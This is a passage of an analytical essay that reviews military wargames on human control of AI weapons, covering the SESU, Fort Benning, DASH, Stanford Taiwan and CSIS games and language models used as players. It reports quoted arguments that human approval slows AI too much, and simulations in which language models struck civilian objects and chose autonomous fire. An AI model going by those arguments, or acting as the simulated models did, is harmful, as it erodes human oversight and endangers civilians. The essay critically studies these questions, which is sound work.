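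### Soldiers who kept interrupting

The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put real soldiers in charge of simulated robots that needed much less help. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* describes the programme, called SESU, based on a conference where reporters could not name the speakers. SESU simulates a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots that can organise themselves, recognise targets and attack them. An expert on the programme said that the humans "constantly want to interrupt" the robots.

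The article describes three drawbacks of human control. Approval takes time, because the robot has to send a picture and wait for someone to look at it. "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose," the expert said. Approval also requires a link that can carry pictures or video while the enemy is jamming. And if people direct every move, the software can't use tactics that no person would have thought of.

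The panellists gave no measurements, and it is unclear whether the soldiers were wrong to interrupt. Some interruptions may have come from the under-trust that Hawley saw in air defence, while others may have stopped a robot from shooting at the wrong thing. Researchers could find out by saving the state of the simulation at each interruption and running a copy from that point without the interruption. If the robots in the copies rarely hit anything they shouldn't have, most of the interruptions slowed the robots without preventing a mistake.

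The third drawback is the most doubtful. An Army scientist on the panel admired the "tricky and interesting tactics" that software finds over many simulated battles. But a commander has to foresee roughly what her weapon will do, which is harder if its tactics surprise her. The tactics may also work only because the simulation leaves something out, such as the people who live in the village.

The same scientist compared military AI to the computer that decides how much fuel to inject into his car's engine, a decision he doesn't want to take part in. He can tell whether that computer works by driving the car, but a commander can't tell whether software has judged civilian harm correctly unless someone on the ground checks afterwards.

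An earlier Army simulation had a different result. In 2019, Captain Philip Belanger and four subordinates at Fort Benning commanded a simulated platoon of 40 soldiers that had to dislodge 120 defenders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame*. With the equipment then in use, the attack "did not go well for us", Belanger said. After the organisers added dozens of drones and ground robots, the platoon won repeatedly without losing a soldier.

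In the first battle with robots, the drones flew ahead, found the enemy and then had to wait for the slower ground vehicles, which gave the defenders time to prepare. By the second or third run, the players could coordinate a single attack. Belanger said that with repetition they also added more control measures and had more of "a human in the loop". So human control increased at Fort Benning as the results improved, whereas the SESU panellists described control as hurting performance.

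The kind of control may explain the difference. The Fort Benning players assigned each robot an area, for example 100 by 500 metres, and let it find its own way there. These areas resemble the limits a commander sets before an attack, and assigning them takes much less time and bandwidth than approving each action. Practice may also explain the difference, since the same five people fought nearly a dozen battles and would probably have improved anyway. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by having a second team practise just as often without the extra control measures.

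Conditions were also unusually favorable to the robots. The defenders couldn't shoot down the drones. The AI that was supposed to combine all the sensor data didn't exist, so a neutral group of people interpreted the data and sent the players summaries by text message. The players therefore had to deal only with human mistakes in interpreting the data, never with a machine's.

The platoon's reach grew from 500 metres to 5,000, so the circular area within its reach grew a hundredfold, from about 0.8 to 79 square kilometres. A newly commissioned lieutenant normally leads a platoon, and Belanger wondered whether one could do this job. Belanger himself had a captain's experience, and he didn't have to look out for civilians across that area while a faulty program labelled them as soldiers.

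### Six thousand options in an hour

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of games called DASH, in which software teams had two weeks to write AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. The first game took place in Las Vegas in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning there seven times faster without adding mistakes.

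In July, the tools had to find the best available weapon for each target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software turned each order into a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from the list. The September game required complete courses of action, such as a plan to protect a disabled ship.

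| | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| July | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, not all of them workable |
| September | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans valid |

The July figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which calculates a 400-fold difference in speed. That figure counts every plan, though a commander carries out only some of them. The Air Force's figure was sixteen-fold. In Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service describes the tools' accuracy as on par with people's. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans wouldn't work, but the two statements can both be true because people also make bad plans.

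Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Someone who had an hour to check all of one tool's options would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, she would look only at the top of each list, so the ranking would determine which options she considers. If she checked only the first five for each problem, she would have about 36 seconds per option.

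That might be enough to notice an absurd plan, but Claude said the mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives one example, a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. A program that overlooks the weather will probably overlook it in all five top options, so a longer list won't help the battle manager. Claude expected that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

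The September figures may be weaker evidence against relying on people than they look. Henley (2026) reports them in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, along with a comment by Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, that his team saw no AI hallucinations. But Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the players problems outside their normal training, an hour to solve them, and about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. The company with the best tool had converted all this material into a form its software could process. The task was only one of 13 steps in making a plan that units can carry out.

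The 97 per cent figure also doesn't show that the developers had fixed the mistake about the weather. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

More importantly for human control, these games counted a plan as valid if it would work tactically, so a valid plan wasn't necessarily lawful. The reported results also don't include how many bad plans the battle managers caught. People who get half their own plans wrong may struggle to spot the machine's errors, although finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding one.

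Even a fairly good reviewer could look like an obstacle. Suppose she receives 100 plans, of which 97 are valid. If she catches half of the invalid plans and wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid ones, she blocks one or two invalid plans and about ten valid ones. An air force that measures only speed and validity will be tempted to remove her, even if one of the invalid plans she blocked would have hit a hospital.

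First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a player, was sceptical before the September game. She said her trust grew because some of the tools' plans were "about 80% solutions". That trust is reasonable if she went on to fix the remaining 20 per cent. To test whether growing trust is justified, organisers of a future DASH game could plant wrong plans among the right ones and count how many of them the players catch on the first and last days.

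### The carrier group in the Taiwan Strait

The Stanford game in *Human vs. Machine* is about the officials who authorise a weapon rather than the people who operate it. In the game, 214 national security experts were divided into 48 teams. Each team played deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in a crisis set in 2026, then in the future.

In the scenario, Chinese maritime militia boats are crowding the ships of an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The boats fire light weapons at a helicopter, but nobody is hurt. The crews of the carrier group are overstretched, and their commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all his ships. It can choose targets and fire by itself, or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, the system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis, and letting it fire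 autonomously improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The teams recommended rules for using force from a list of seven, and could tick more than one. Three of the options correspond closely to positions on the grid for "target" and "engage":

- The AI chooses the target and fires.
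- The AI chooses the target and a person decides whether to fire.
- A person decides both.

The other options were to let the commander fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any suitable weapon, to hold fire unless fired upon, to hold fire unless the president approved firing, or to hold fire at all costs.

The researchers randomly varied what teams read about the system's accuracy and the crew's training. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. Some read that the crew had only basic training, with hands-on practice for a few, and others that the crew had trained thoroughly under stress.

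In the second part of the game, the president had switched the system on, regardless of what the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, one of the destroyers fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while others learned that it was protesting but had pulled its boats back. The teams had to choose a response.

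China's behaviour had a detectable effect on the response, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the rules the teams recommended.

The result for accuracy is surprising because the gap between the two systems was large. Over 300 encounters, a system with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy would misjudge 45 to 90, compared with 3 to 15 for the more accurate system. One would expect officials who wanted to avoid escalation to allow automatic fire less readily with the less accurate system.

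If real officials also ignore such figures, briefing them on reliability and training isn't enough. Horowitz and Scharre list testing and training as conditions of control, but these have no effect if the person giving permission treats good and bad results alike. An armed force could instead set thresholds in advance, so that a ship's crew can't use automatic fire until both the system and the crew meet them. The second approval under Directive 3000.09 works a little like this.

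There are less worrying explanations. With 48 teams, only a very large effect was likely to show up (see the discussion of sample size). The figures were a small part of a long briefing, and every team read that the system had passed all its tests. A team that wanted a person to make every firing decision had little reason to change its mind when the accuracy rose. "Accuracy" was also ambiguous, because a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time might overlook dangerous boats or shoot at harmless ones. An official who fears the first mistake will want different rules from one who fears the second.

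The game doesn't show whether training improves control, because none of the players operated the weapon and the misfire was scripted. A well-trained crew with a 99 per cent accurate system killed the same fishermen as a poorly trained crew with an inaccurate one. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to train two groups of operators differently and have both operate the system.

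The contrast with China's behaviour is also less informative than it seems. The news about China came later and bore directly on the teams' task of deciding how to respond to China, so an effect was to be expected.

Some of the variation came from differences between the teams. Of the teams that chose aggressive actions in the first part, 94 per cent also chose them in the second, compared with 65 per cent of the teams that began with de-escalatory actions. Who sits on the committee may therefore matter a good deal. But these figures don't measure attitudes to human control, because the study's scale classed all three ways of using the weapon as aggressive, whether a person or the AI decided to fire.

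### When the rival's AI is unknown

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two crisis games to study how people behave when the AI belongs to the other side. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS criticizes earlier warnings about AI and escalation for relying mostly on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames.

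The players advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from a crisis through limited missile strikes to a large conventional attack. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had such capabilities but not their extent or how Purple used them.

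For the most part, knowing about Purple's AI made no significant difference. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and judged the risk of nuclear escalation to be about the same. But in the last round, the group that didn't know about the AI recommended a stronger conventional response. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which CSIS interprets as an attempt to make up for what they didn't know.

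CSIS describes at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. The finding is plausible, but someone should repeat the game before a government bases its intelligence priorities on it. CSIS concludes from the null results that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but 29 players are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. CSIS itself wants more players, including more from outside the United States.

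An army's choice of targets can weaken or strengthen the enemy's human control, which the debate on human control has mostly overlooked. Some players worried that attacking Purple's communications would force its software to work with old information and give its leaders worse advice. Players who knew about Purple's AI also talked about striking Purple's decision-support systems to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. On a smaller scale, jamming a drone can remove human control if the drone attacks on its own after losing its link.

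### Language models as players

Human players are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *Human vs. Machine* ran its Taiwan game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions, and played 80 games in each set-up.

For 16 of the game's 21 actions, there was no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But this count gives equal weight to gathering intelligence and opening fire, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to put the defences on automatic. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI choose targets while a person decided whether to fire.

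The president's priorities also affected the two models differently. When the researchers included them in the briefing, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often and chose automatic fire 14 points more often. With GPT-4o, the only significant change was that it less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Although one of the three priorities was avoiding escalation, adding them made neither model more careful.

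The longer the imaginary officials talked, the less likely the models were to hold fire at all costs or to leave the AI weapon unused. But the characters made short statements and almost always agreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to discuss the options. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". For wargamers who most value the arguments between players, this alone rules out replacing people with models.

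The models are now several generations old, and the researchers expected newer ones to produce better discussions, so the test is worth repeating with each new model.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether language models choose unlawful targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played the states involved in 90 simulated crises, each lasting many turns, across three regions. Drinkall measured how often the models attacked civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses, and assigned each action a value for the civilian casualties it might cause.

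All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

The average casualty value of the models' attacks also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase of about two thirds. An officer who found the first proposals acceptable and then checked less carefully would be paying the least attention when the proposals were most harmful.

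Drinkall compared the models only with one another, so his figures don't show whether human experts would have chosen better targets. He tested off-the-shelf models and doesn't claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. He also estimated the casualty values himself, for a fictional list of actions. A list with fewer civilian objects would have given the models fewer chances to break the law.

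The League and Dawson games of 2026 suggest that a model's instructions can still matter a great deal. But like Drinkall's simulations, these games had no human players for comparison.

Some armed forces want to use language models as advisers, and in that role it matters less whether a model overlooks the same things as a tired corporal. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a 2025 Pentagon project in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are to build a planning system that drafts operations and tests them in automated wargames. In such a system, it is the model's choices that need testing, and hundreds of inexpensive simulated games are a good way to start, although they can't show what an officer will do with the model's advice.

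### Which condition each game tests

Most of these games were about speed, escalation or winning, so they provide only indirect evidence about human control. The table groups them by the condition of control for which they provide the most evidence.

| Condition | What happened | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | RAND's players identified capabilities that commanders must understand | One play of each game |
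| Understanding the enemy's systems | CSIS's players struck harder when they knew less about the rival's AI | One significant result among at least six |
| Reliability and training | Neither changed what the Stanford teams authorised | Nobody operated the weapon |
| Limits on area and task | The Fort Benning players added control measures and coordinated better | They were also getting more practice |
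| Timely intervention | SESU's soldiers lost speed by interrupting, and opponents exploited RAND's remotely operated vehicles | No count of the mistakes that people prevented |
| Critical review of proposals | DASH's tools were faster than people, and in September the best was more often right | No published count of bad plans caught |
| Lawful choice of targets | Drinkall's language models attacked civilian objects | No human players |

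The table leaves out accountability because none of the games tested it. The Stanford game came closest, since an American weapon killed fishermen who may have posed no threat. But the list of actions the teams could then choose from covered only how to deal with China, from diplomacy and economic punishment to cyber operations and an invasion. It did not include switching the weapon off or finding out why it had fired, though a team could write in its overall plan that the Navy should do either.

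After the misfire, researchers could easily add questions asking each team who had authorised the weapon, what that person knew about its accuracy, and whether the ships should go on using it. They could also let the team's recommendation take effect, so that its members would have to answer for a decision they had made.
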